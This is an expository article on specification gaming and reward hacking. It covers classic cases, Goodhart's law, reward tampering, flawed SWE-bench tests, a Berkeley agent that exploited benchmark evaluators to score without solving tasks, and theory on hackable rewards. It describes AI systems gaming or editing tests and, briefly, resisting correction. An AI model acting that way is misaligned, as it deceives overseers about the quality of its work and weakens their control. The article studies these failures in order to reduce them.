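# Specification gaming and systems that select their own objectives

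## What specification gaming is and who sets an objective

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This is the usual definition, from *Specification gaming* by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI company DeepMind. A pupil who copies a classmate's homework, for example, hands in the right answers but learns nothing. By 2020 the DeepMind group had gathered about 60 examples from AI systems. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, many of them cases of gaming, and argue that the problem persists in newer and larger models.

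Specification gaming arises from the gap between what people want and what they write down. Their intent is what they want from a piece of work, whether or not they have written it down. The goal is the outcome a system is meant to bring about, such as a faster service that still works. People judge whether the system has reached the goal by using a measure, which may be a test, a score or a reward. A measure that stands in for something harder to observe is also called a proxy. The goal and the measure together make up the objective, and the specification is the written or coded statement of that objective, including its requirements, tests and constraints. The evaluator is whatever applies the measure, which may be a program, a model acting as judge, or a person. When the specification is a reward or a score, many authors use the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" interchangeably.

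### Agents, rewards and test suites

An agent is a system that takes many steps on its own, using tools, to reach an objective. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the two parts of current coding agents. One is a large language model, which only receives and returns text. The other is the harness, ordinary code that surrounds the model. The harness sends the task to the model, runs any commands in the model's reply (such as reading a file, editing a file or running a program), adds the results to a running record and sends the whole record back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a reply that contains no command. The loop itself does not check the quality of the work.

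Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on a numerical reward. Dharna and colleagues illustrate it with a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot gains reward for bringing the mug to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Over many trials, training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent learns to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. This sum includes only the rewards, not what the designers intended, so a robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter may learn to push things under tables.

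A test suite is a set of small programs that run a piece of software on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Developers wrote such suites to catch their own mistakes, but the results can also be used to reward an agent. Usually, the agent receives a snapshot of a software project from before a repair and a description of the fault. Its reward depends on hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass after the developers' repair. Gui notes that this method scales because no person has to judge the work. It also encourages shortcuts, and nearly every current model that Gui tested tried to find the answer in its environment, mostly on the hardest problems.

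### Two early cases

The best-known example comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), in which Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. The team therefore added partial rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, with a reward of 1 for stacking it. They counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 cm above the table, which they took to be "only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

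That assumption failed in practice. The program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent collected it by flipping the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues give the reference point as the bottom face of a red block. When the block is upside down, its bottom face is high off the table, even though the agent hasn't lifted or stacked it. They suggest that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, conditions that are easy to forget until someone has seen the trick.

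Popov and colleagues did train their arm to stack, and the trained policies succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. One change that helped was starting some training trials partway through a successful attempt. The arm could then learn from a reward for the finished stack alone, without partial rewards.

The other case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post about the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced, so they used it as the reward in training. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing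 each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's points as a shaping reward, a partial reward that designers add to guide learning. OpenAI's own account describes them as the game's ordinary score. The difference matters a little, because it means OpenAI adopted an existing measure rather than writing a faulty formula. That measure had presumably worked well enough for people, since nearly all of them try to finish the race anyway. The game calculated the score exactly as its makers intended, whereas the Lego case involved a slip in the code.

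Whether either episode counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the exercise. The boat is a success if the aim is to find out whether a learning algorithm can maximise a score, as Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind grant. They compare the flipped block with Move 37, which astonished experts when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played it in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Nobody had expected either solution, but AlphaGo's designers wanted only a win under the rules, so the specification was right and the surprise was welcome. They place such solutions on a spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad. They also observe that a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weak one would miss, so a small mistake in the specification can do more harm as algorithms improve.

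### Goodhart's law

Economists and social scientists knew about this problem long before anyone trained an AI agent to race a boat. In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once officials rely on it to steer the economy. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary for open research, credits the popular wording to Strathern, who wrote of examinations in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

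Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which the link between a goal and its measure fails. The simplest is statistical. Suppose the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise. Whoever picks the cases with the highest M picks partly for high G and partly for high noise, so G will on average fall short of M. This "regressional" effect occurs with any inexact measure. In the "extremal" variety, hard selection pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. The lagoon is a fair example, because score tracked racing until an agent searched where human players had little reason to go. "Causal" failures come from the intervention itself, as when someone uses a model of wind speeds to site so many windmills that they alter the wind. "Adversarial" failures need another party with aims of its own. The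 stock example is the story, possibly untrue, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

The law explains why a measure needs monitoring when it is being optimized, but it does not imply that every measure will fail, or fail badly. OpenAI says its imperfect proxies often work well.

### Tampering, honest error and the wrong goal

People use "gaming" loosely for almost any bad result from a machine, and three neighbouring problems call for different remedies.

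Reward tampering means changing the measure, or the process that reports it, instead of doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates the reward that designers intend from the reward that the agent observes. In its running example, an agent in a grid of squares earns one point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock. The agent tampers with the reward function if it rewrites the formula so that rocks also earn points, and with the function's input if it feeds the formula false information about what lies in the goal area. The paper explicitly excludes the gaming of a reward function that the agent leaves unchanged. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test has tampered, while one that writes code to recognise the test's inputs and return the expected answers has gamed the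 test without changing it.

The literature disagrees on how to classify tampering. Krakovna and colleagues treat it as a challenge within specification gaming, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that it can be seen as a system learning the wrong goal. Under either view, tampering differs in practice from gaming an intact test, because locking the test files stops an agent from deleting tests but not from writing code that recognises them.

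An honest error is a failed attempt at the real task, such as when a boat misjudges a bend and finishes last. The boat in the lagoon never attempted the race. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post that introduced the master list of cases, reserves the term "specification gaming" for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". It can be hard to tell whether a behaviour is clearly a hack, since wrong work can pass its tests without any trick.

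Specification gaming can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a bug in the mathematics library SymPy. Under one setting, SymPy rejected a point with real coordinates and reported that they were imaginary. The library's developers repaired the check. CodeStory, an AI tool, produced a patch (a proposed change to the code) that skipped the check under that setting, so SymPy also accepted imaginary coordinates. The patch passed the tests. Wang and colleagues read the patch as a failure to find the cause of the bug, which would make it an honest mistake. But a programmer who knew the cause and wanted only to suppress the error message could have written the same code. Telling the two apart requires a record of how the patch was produced.

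Specification gaming also differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though the specification is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, a partner in the simulation visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and lost more and more reward, although it could observe the losses. It still steered skilfully past obstacles, but it had learned the wrong goal because following the partner and visiting the spheres in order had produced the same behaviour throughout training. An agent that games its specification would instead collect high reward for doing the wrong thing.

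As a control, Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down. It got stuck near one edge of the map and did nothing coherent, which shows incompetence rather than a wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives a simpler example of a wrong goal, in which an agent rewarded if and only if it collects a coin learns to run to the end of the level instead. A better reward formula would help neither this agent nor the follower, because their reward formulas were already correct. They needed training in situations where the intended goal and the learned goal required different behavior.

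### What a passing test is worth

Even a good test suite passes some wrong work, and how much that matters depends on how hard the task is. In an invented example, an agent produces 1,000 candidate patches for one fault. Of these, 50 (5%) are right and pass the tests, 10 (1%) are wrong but also pass, and the rest fail. So five in six of the 60 passing patches are right.

If the fault is harder but the tests are the same, perhaps only 5 patches in 1,000 (0.5%) are right, while 10 (1%) are again wrong but pass. Fifteen patches then pass, and a third of them are right. This share is lower than before because there are fewer right patches, while the number of wrong patches that pass is unchanged. In general, if a share r of all candidates is right and a share w is wrong but passes, the chance that a passing patch is right is r/(r + w).

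Repeated attempts do not make a pass more reliable. An agent needs about 17 attempts on average to get a pass on the easier fault, and about 67 on the harder one. However many attempts it takes, the chance that the pass is correct is five in six for the easier fault and one in three for the harder one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue more generally in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that repeated sampling cannot lower the chance that a checker accepts a wrong answer. They also found that problems which take more attempts tend to be harder and so more prone to false passes. A proof checker that never accepts a false proof avoids this problem, but test suites do not.

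Stroebl and colleagues assign a penalty to each wrong answer that gets through, and we can do the same with the invented numbers. If a right patch is worth one unit, accepting every passing patch gives a net benefit on the easier fault as long as the penalty for a wrong one is below five units. On the harder fault, the penalty must be below half a unit. For code that guards customers' money, that limit would rule out accepting patches on the tests alone. If this test suite supplied the reward in training, two out of every three rewards on the harder fault would reinforce wrong patches.

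Wang and colleagues examined patches that three older AI systems had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from Python projects. The benchmark ran only the test files that developers had changed along with their own repair. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then generated extra tests to compare each patch with the developers' version and found that 29.6% behaved differently. They inspected 77 of those by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong, from which they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect. These rates are weak evidence about current systems, and they include honest errors as well as gaming. They do show that a patch can pass the benchmark's tests and still be incorrect, even on tasks that people had screened for quality.

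### Goal, measure, tasks and steps

In the Lego and boat cases, people decided everything except the movements. A coding agent can decide much more. Any piece of work involves choosing the goal, the measure, the tasks (which pieces of work to take on to reach the goal) and the steps (the individual actions within a task). An engineer might, for example, tell a coding agent to "make this service faster".

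Suppose the engineer leaves only the steps to the agent. She explains that she wants pages to load faster without breaking anything, and she asks the agent to rewrite one slow database query. She will judge the result by the typical response time on a fixed set of recorded requests and by the existing tests. The agent chooses which files to open, which commands to run and how to write the new query. It can still game the objective, for instance by storing the answers to the recorded requests and returning them instead of querying the database.

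Next she lets the agent choose the tasks as well. She still sets the goal and the measure, but the agent now studies the service and decides that the query can wait and that compressing images will save more time. Her judgement about where the problem lies no longer guides the work. If the measure is the typical response time, the agent may choose tasks that speed up the typical request and leave the slowest ones unchanged.

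If the agent also chooses the measure, it has to decide what "faster" means. It could time typical requests or the slowest 1%, on a quiet test machine or under live traffic, and it could count a slightly outdated page as a response. An honest engineer might defend any of these choices. Each would count different patches as successes, so the engineer who reads "40% faster" in the agent's summary has to ask what the agent timed.

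Finally, she lets the agent choose the goal. The agent may conclude that customers leave because the payment page confuses them, not because of speed, and start redesigning the page. It could be right. But her order no longer determines what counts as failure, so the work can be checked only against her intent, which she may never have written down.

An objective is self-set when the system has chosen or revised the tasks, the measure or the goal. Choosing only the steps does not qualify, although an agent that does so can look very independent, because steps serve a further goal. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental goal as a means of obtaining reward, which requires that the agent can bring about some event and that the event raises the reward it observes. An agent that adds a cache (a store of ready-made answers) to the service has not decided that caches are worth having. If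 the cache doesn't shorten response times, it fails by a standard the engineer set. If she replaced her measure with one for memory use, the same agent would have reason to remove the cache.

The boundary between goals and steps is less clear in practice than in the definition. An engineer's task may be one step in her manager's plan, so it is useful to ask who sets the standard the work has to meet. A step can also become a goal if someone attaches a reward to it. In their Lego experiments, Popov and colleagues saw agents that grasped the brick but did not stack it, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. An agent that controls only the steps may also have access to the files that store the measure. If it edits a test as one of its steps, it takes control of part of the measure without anyone having given it that control.

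Researchers and engineers disagree about how much of this to delegate and what to do with the part that people keep. Some attribute gaming to faulty specifications and tests, and want to write better ones. Others treat any stated objective only as evidence of what people want, which a system should interpret and not simply maximise. Some hold that systems should revise their own objectives, including the measures, as they work. Others argue that in software work people should keep control of the objectives, even when machines choose and carry out nearly all the steps.

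## The view that better specifications and tests are the remedy

People who hold this view treat specification gaming as a fault in the specification or its evaluator. An agent that gets full marks for the wrong work exposes a specific gap. Engineers can close that gap and add a test for it, as they do with other software faults, and each repair leaves less room for gaming.

Past cases give this view some support. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by simulated evolution, describes a program-repair tool called GenProg. The tool generates many variants of a faulty program and makes more new variants from those that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, with tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program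 so that it always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. According to the collection, researchers eventually got improved programs in all such cases by changing the measure or forbidding certain behaviour.

### Completing the requirements for a sorting program

Suppose a sorting program receives the list 3, 1, 2, 1. If the only requirement is that the output is in order, an empty list passes. An engineer might add that the output must be as long as the input, but 0, 0, 0, 0 would still pass. She might then require both lists to contain the same numbers, but 1, 2, 3, 3 would pass because no requirement covers how often each number occurs. She can fix this by requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input, which means that each number occurs equally often in both lists. She can then drop the requirements about length and contents.

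*Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), a paper on proving sorting programs correct, defines a sorting algorithm by the same two requirements. A function f is a sorting algorithm if, for every list l, f(l) is a permutation (a rearrangement) of l and is in increasing order. For a list of whole numbers, exactly one output satisfies both, because the smallest number has to come first, as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on. A program that meets this specification therefore cannot return a wrong list.

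A program that meets both requirements may still not do everything the engineer wants. Neither requirement limits running time, so the program may try every rearrangement of the list until it finds a sorted one, and 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements. If the program sorts customer orders by date, orders with the same date may come out in any sequence, though she may have wanted them to keep their original one. She can add a requirement for each of these, but only after she has thought of it.

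A machine can catch some omissions in a specification. In *Djinnlang* (2026), a programming language in which people write specifications and a language model writes the code, the model has to prove that the sorting specification allows only one result. It can do this for whole numbers, because any two of them have a definite order, but the verifier flags a problem when the type of data has no such order. The same requirement would have exposed the specification "the output is in order", since countless lists satisfy it. *Djinnlang* also encourages people to state some things twice, and this redundancy let its verifier catch realistic mistakes in a specification for printing integers.

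### What a proof can and cannot establish

Tests try a program on a sample of inputs, while formal verification covers every permitted input. A person or a language model writes a proof that the program always meets its specification, and a proof-checking program confirms each step. For the sorting program, such a proof would rule out a wrong output for any list.

This method has remained rare because writing proofs takes so much work, but language models are reducing that work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications in three languages and asked for code and a proof that it met the specification. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, usually within five attempts. The programs were typically under 100 lines, and stronger models have appeared since.

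A sound proof checker never passes code that violates the specification. But it cannot establish that the specification matches the intent, because a proof relates formal statements to each other, and intent is not a formal statement. If someone wrote the intent down in a formal language and proved that the specification agreed with it, that text would be a second specification, which might also fail to match the intent.

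One task from Bursuc and colleagues is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of 0s and 1s with the smallest place first. The specification requires the output to contain only 0s and 1s and to have the right value. For 1 + 1, it allows both [0, 1] and [0, 1, 0, 0], since extra zeros in the higher places don't change the value. Whether the longer answer is wrong depends on what people want the list for.

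The team also checked by hand five randomly chosen successful solutions for each language and source of tasks. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. Models sometimes met a weak specification with a trivial program, which Bursuc and colleagues count as a correct solution to a different task from the one intended. The sample is small, and language models had translated many of the specifications, so these rates are a poor guide to how often careful engineers would make these mistakes. They do show that a program can be proved to meet its specification without doing what was intended.

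Even comparing a new specification with a trusted one is hard to automate. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) examines the task of sorting a list of integers and removing duplicates. The trusted specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the deduplicated input in nondecreasing order. A machine-written alternative requires the output to be strictly increasing, with no duplicates and the same members as the input. Both describe the same outputs, but an automatic search failed to show that they are equivalent, and the alternative scored only 0.171 out of 1 on a measure of shared logical parts.

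So a person still has to read the specification, but not the code. This makes review easier when the specification is shorter and clearer than the program, and it is part of the appeal of specification-driven development, in which engineers maintain the specification and agents write the code.

### Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach

Most software has no formal specification, so engineers rely on tests and try to protect them, for example by hiding them from the agent. An agent that can read the tests can write code that works only for those inputs, so Bursuc and colleagues withheld their unit tests (tests of individual functions) from the models and ran them only afterwards. Hiding tests makes the task description more important, because the agent must work out from it alone what the tests will require.

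Engineers can also leave some checks out of the reward. If an agent's score rises on the rewarded checks but not on the held-out ones, the improvement is probably gaming. This works only while nobody optimizes for the held-out checks. A team that trains 50 versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best held-out score has begun to optimize for that score.

Separating the evaluator from the agent guards against tampering. The evaluator runs where the agent cannot write, takes only the finished work from the agent, and computes the score itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports an attempt to hide part of the evaluator from the system, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. However, none of these protections fixes a weak requirement. A hidden, perfectly isolated test that the output is in order would still pass the empty list.

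### How good present tests are

Many current tests lack even these protections. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley described an agent it had built to exploit eight leading benchmarks for AI agents. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on five of them and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving a single task. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computing. The team blamed poor isolation between agents and evaluators more than ordinary bugs in the scoring code. These results show that the benchmarks can be exploited, but not that other agents earned their published scores this way.

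In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, members of the same team (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten benchmarks and obtained near-perfect scores on nine. They then had a coding agent patch the flaws and ran their auditing tool again to look for new ones. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but the tool often found others, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks.

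On those four benchmarks, which already had features such as strong isolation and deterministic scoring, three rounds of patching brought the share from near 100% to under 10%, and on two of them to zero. Benchmarks in which the agent and the evaluator shared an environment, including SWE-bench Verified, remained exploitable because patches to the code could not undo that design choice. This is good evidence that engineers can reduce gaming if they design benchmarks to resist it from the start. But a rate of zero means only that this tool found no more exploits, and a more capable one might.

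A test can be faulty even if the agent never interferes with it. It may accept wrong work, which is the fault that gaming exploits, or reject correct work, so that an agent that did what people wanted gets no credit. Fixing one fault can make the other worse. For instance, an engineer who tightens a test to block a shortcut may also block a legitimate solution she had not foreseen.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan (2026) of two collections of coding tasks, including SWE-bench Verified. For between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted at least one wrong solution. This is compatible with the earlier estimate that about 11% of passing patches were incorrect, because the audit's figure is a share of tasks rather than of patches.

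The best-known evidence on tests that reject correct work is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix need not share. In 18.8%, they checked for functionality that the description never mentioned, and another 5.1% had other flaws.

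In one of these problems, the developers' repair added a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the description doesn't mention it, so a correct repair with a different function name fails. In another, the developers fixed three faults at once, and the tests check for all three even though the description covers only one.

OpenAI selected problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% figure applies only to those problems. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark would be about 16%. Wang and colleagues at Berkeley cite the audit as evidence of tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but OpenAI reported tests that rejected correct solutions.

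When tests reject correct patches, a pass also becomes weaker evidence of correctness. In the invented example of the harder fault, 5 of the 15 passing patches were correct. If the tests also rejected four of those five, 11 patches would pass and only one of them would be correct.

Narrow tests also favour a model that has already seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail remembered from the release notes of Django, a web framework, about a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task wording. Although the tests were hidden, the training data included the fixes, which were public.

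OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. That benchmark was one of the nine on which the Berkeley researchers got near-perfect scores without solving tasks. OpenAI has since audited it too, after the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### What better checkers do in training

If gaming comes from a faulty evaluator, a better evaluator should remove it. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* with small logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and lists which trains go east. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A weak checker only compares the answer's predictions with the list, so it also passes an answer that names the eastbound trains one by one.

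The researchers' stricter checker renames every train and car, leaves colours and other properties unchanged, and applies the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names does not. They trained two models that differed only in which checker supplied the reward. With the weak checker, a gap between its score and the score under renaming opened midway through training and kept widening. With the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

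This is the strongest experimental support for the view, because only the checker changed. But it comes from one narrow kind of puzzle, in which renaming cleanly separates a rule from a list of names, and ordinary software work seldom offers such a clear check.

Zhang obtained a more modest result with programming tasks. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short tasks, basing the reward on the original tests (about three per task) in some runs and on a larger set (about 105 per task) in others. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.2 points higher on tasks kept out of training. Two other small models also showed little difference.

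The model already produced the same wrong outputs before training, and the rate of rewarded errors did not grow during training. The weak tests seem to have rewarded mistakes that the model made anyway, without teaching it to look for loopholes. Better tests made the score more accurate but barely improved the model's programming, at least for small models over 400 training steps. The larger test set also had faults. Of the 2,821 solutions that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, Zhang could confirm only about 48% as wrong.

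Engineers can look for such weaknesses before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to expose its mistakes before any model learns from them.

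*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training does not help detect wrong answers that the checker has accepted, because they appear in the record as passes, just as right answers do. The paper proposes auditing some of the answers independently and using the results to correct the training. Under certain conditions this both reduces gaming and increases correctness, and it did so in experiments on simple one-step decisions. Better evaluators therefore depend on judgements from outside the evaluator.

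### Why an inexact reward is almost always hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* when it is safe to optimize a proxy. Their answer concerns policies, the rules an agent uses to choose its actions. A deterministic policy picks one action in each situation, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability.

Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under the true reward function, and J₂(π) its expected total under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

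J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The reward functions are unhackable if the set of policies contains no pair, π and π′, for which switching from π′ to π raises the proxy score but makes the real result worse.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where people value each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. To gain proxy reward, the robot has to clean at least one more of those two rooms, which adds at least 1 to the value people get, and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1.

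The same two reward functions become hackable if the robot can choose rooms with some probability. If it cleans each room half the time, the true value is 1.5 and the proxy value is 1. If the probability rises to 0.6 each for the attic and the bedroom and falls to 0.2 for the kitchen, the proxy value rises to 1.2 but the true value falls to 1.4.

The theorem generalises this. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same value) or they are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order). A trivial reward is useless for training, so a simplified reward can be both useful and unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward.

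The reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in situation s, with later times counting for less. Then the expected reward is J = Σ R(s, a)F(s, a), where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s. Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are these counts. Among the directions in which the counts can change, let u be the one that increases the total true reward fastest, and v the one that increases the total proxy reward fastest.

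If the proxy's direction v and the true reward's direction u are both nonzero and differ by an angle θ, a small step along d = v/|v| − u/|u| raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The proxy changes at the rate v·d = |v|(1 − cos θ), which is positive, and the true reward at the rate u·d = −|u|(1 − cos θ), which is negative. Such a step is always possible from a policy that gives every action some probability, because its probabilities can shift slightly in any direction. The only exceptions are when one of the directions is zero (a trivial reward) or the two are the same (equivalent rewards). For the cleaning robot, d points towards cleaning the attic and bedroom more and the kitchen less, as in the example.

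Skalse and colleagues show that considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because policies can still change slightly in every direction. They also conclude that a narrow reward, written for a single task, will always be hackable relative to one that covers everything people value.

The complete sorting specification is an exception if people care only about the output, because a reward for meeting both requirements then ranks policies exactly as people do. If they also care about speed, the reward may favour a program that tries every rearrangement and is always right over a fast one that fails once in a million runs.

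### Hackable does not mean hacked

The theorem shows that there are two policies the proxy ranks in the wrong order, but it doesn't show that training will move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also includes harmless cases, such as a policy with a low proxy score and an enormous true value that no learner would find. They give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that later work could ignore small losses of true reward, or weigh policies by how likely training is to reach them.

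*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement of unhackability "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a definition of reward hacking should first establish that the proxy was reasonable. If someone rewards an agent for the exact opposite of what they want, the result will be bad, but nobody would call that reward hacking.

Restricting the set of policies can also make an inexact proxy safe. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, there is a nontrivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward and stops when two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. A tie does not count as hacking. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a set, which is why the proxy for the attic and bedroom worked at first. But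 the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and the proxy for the attic alone was hackable even among deterministic policies.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a set of two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward. Under the paper's assumptions, the repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable on that set, so an agent that moves from the reference policy to the new one cannot gain repaired reward while losing true reward. The guarantee does not cover policies the agent passes through on the way, but it may be enough for engineers who only want to know whether the new version is worse than the old.

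Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimization, and validating a trained policy before deployment. Isolating the evaluator limits the available policies by removing every one that edits the tests. But the agent can shift its remaining actions slightly, so the theorem still applies to them.

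## The view that a stated objective is only evidence of what people want

If agents can game almost any inexact reward, one response is to stop building systems that only maximise the reward they receive. People who hold this view want a system to treat the specification as evidence of the intent behind it. Similarly, a pupil who understands why the teacher set the homework knows that copying it defeats its purpose, even if no rule forbids it.

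In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) argues that AI has relied on a "standard model" in which people define a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This suits puzzles and games, whose rules define success. Elsewhere, people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, a problem Russell compares to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always used to undo the first two. A more capable machine will pursue a flawed objective more effectively. It may also resist anyone who tries to correct it, because a correction would keep it from achieving that objective.

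In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed three principles as an alternative. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which for Russell includes commands, permissions, inaction and the things people have made. When an engineer tells a coding agent to make a service faster, her instruction is evidence of what she wants, and so are the tests she wrote last year and the changes she has rejected since.

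The standard model is a special case that applies when people can state everything that matters. The complete sorting specification comes close to doing so. In other cases, the machine's uncertainty about the objective changes its behaviour if it can still learn more about that objective. If it can't, it might as well maximise the average of the possible objectives. Russell and his colleagues study the case where the machine can learn as an "assistance game", in which a person knows the reward function and a machine has to maximise it without knowing it.

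### Reading a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied this idea to the reward function. In their example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, but she doesn't think of lava. The robot's sensors were never trained on lava, so they produce a meaningless reading when it meets some. The reward it calculates for crossing is therefore arbitrary, and a robot that takes that reward literally may drive into the lava.

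Their method asks which true preferences would have led a reasonably competent designer to write this reward for the setting she had in mind. If w̃ stands for the reward she wrote, w* for her true preferences and M̃ for that setting, the model assumes that

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the expected value, by her true preferences, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃. The number β expresses how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives the probability of each possible w* once the robot has seen w̃.

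Alice's setting contained no lava, so a penalty for lava would have changed nothing there. Someone who dreads lava would therefore be just as likely to write her reward as someone who doesn't mind it, and the robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was before. It learns much more about dirt and grass, because the numbers she chose for them did affect its path.

A robot that is uncertain about its reward function can still take risks if it maximises the average reward. Suppose that a short cut across one square of lava saves 2 points, and that the square itself may be worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. The short cut is worth +2 on average, so the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst of the plausible reward functions instead. The short cut is worth −8 under that rule, so the robot goes round the lava.

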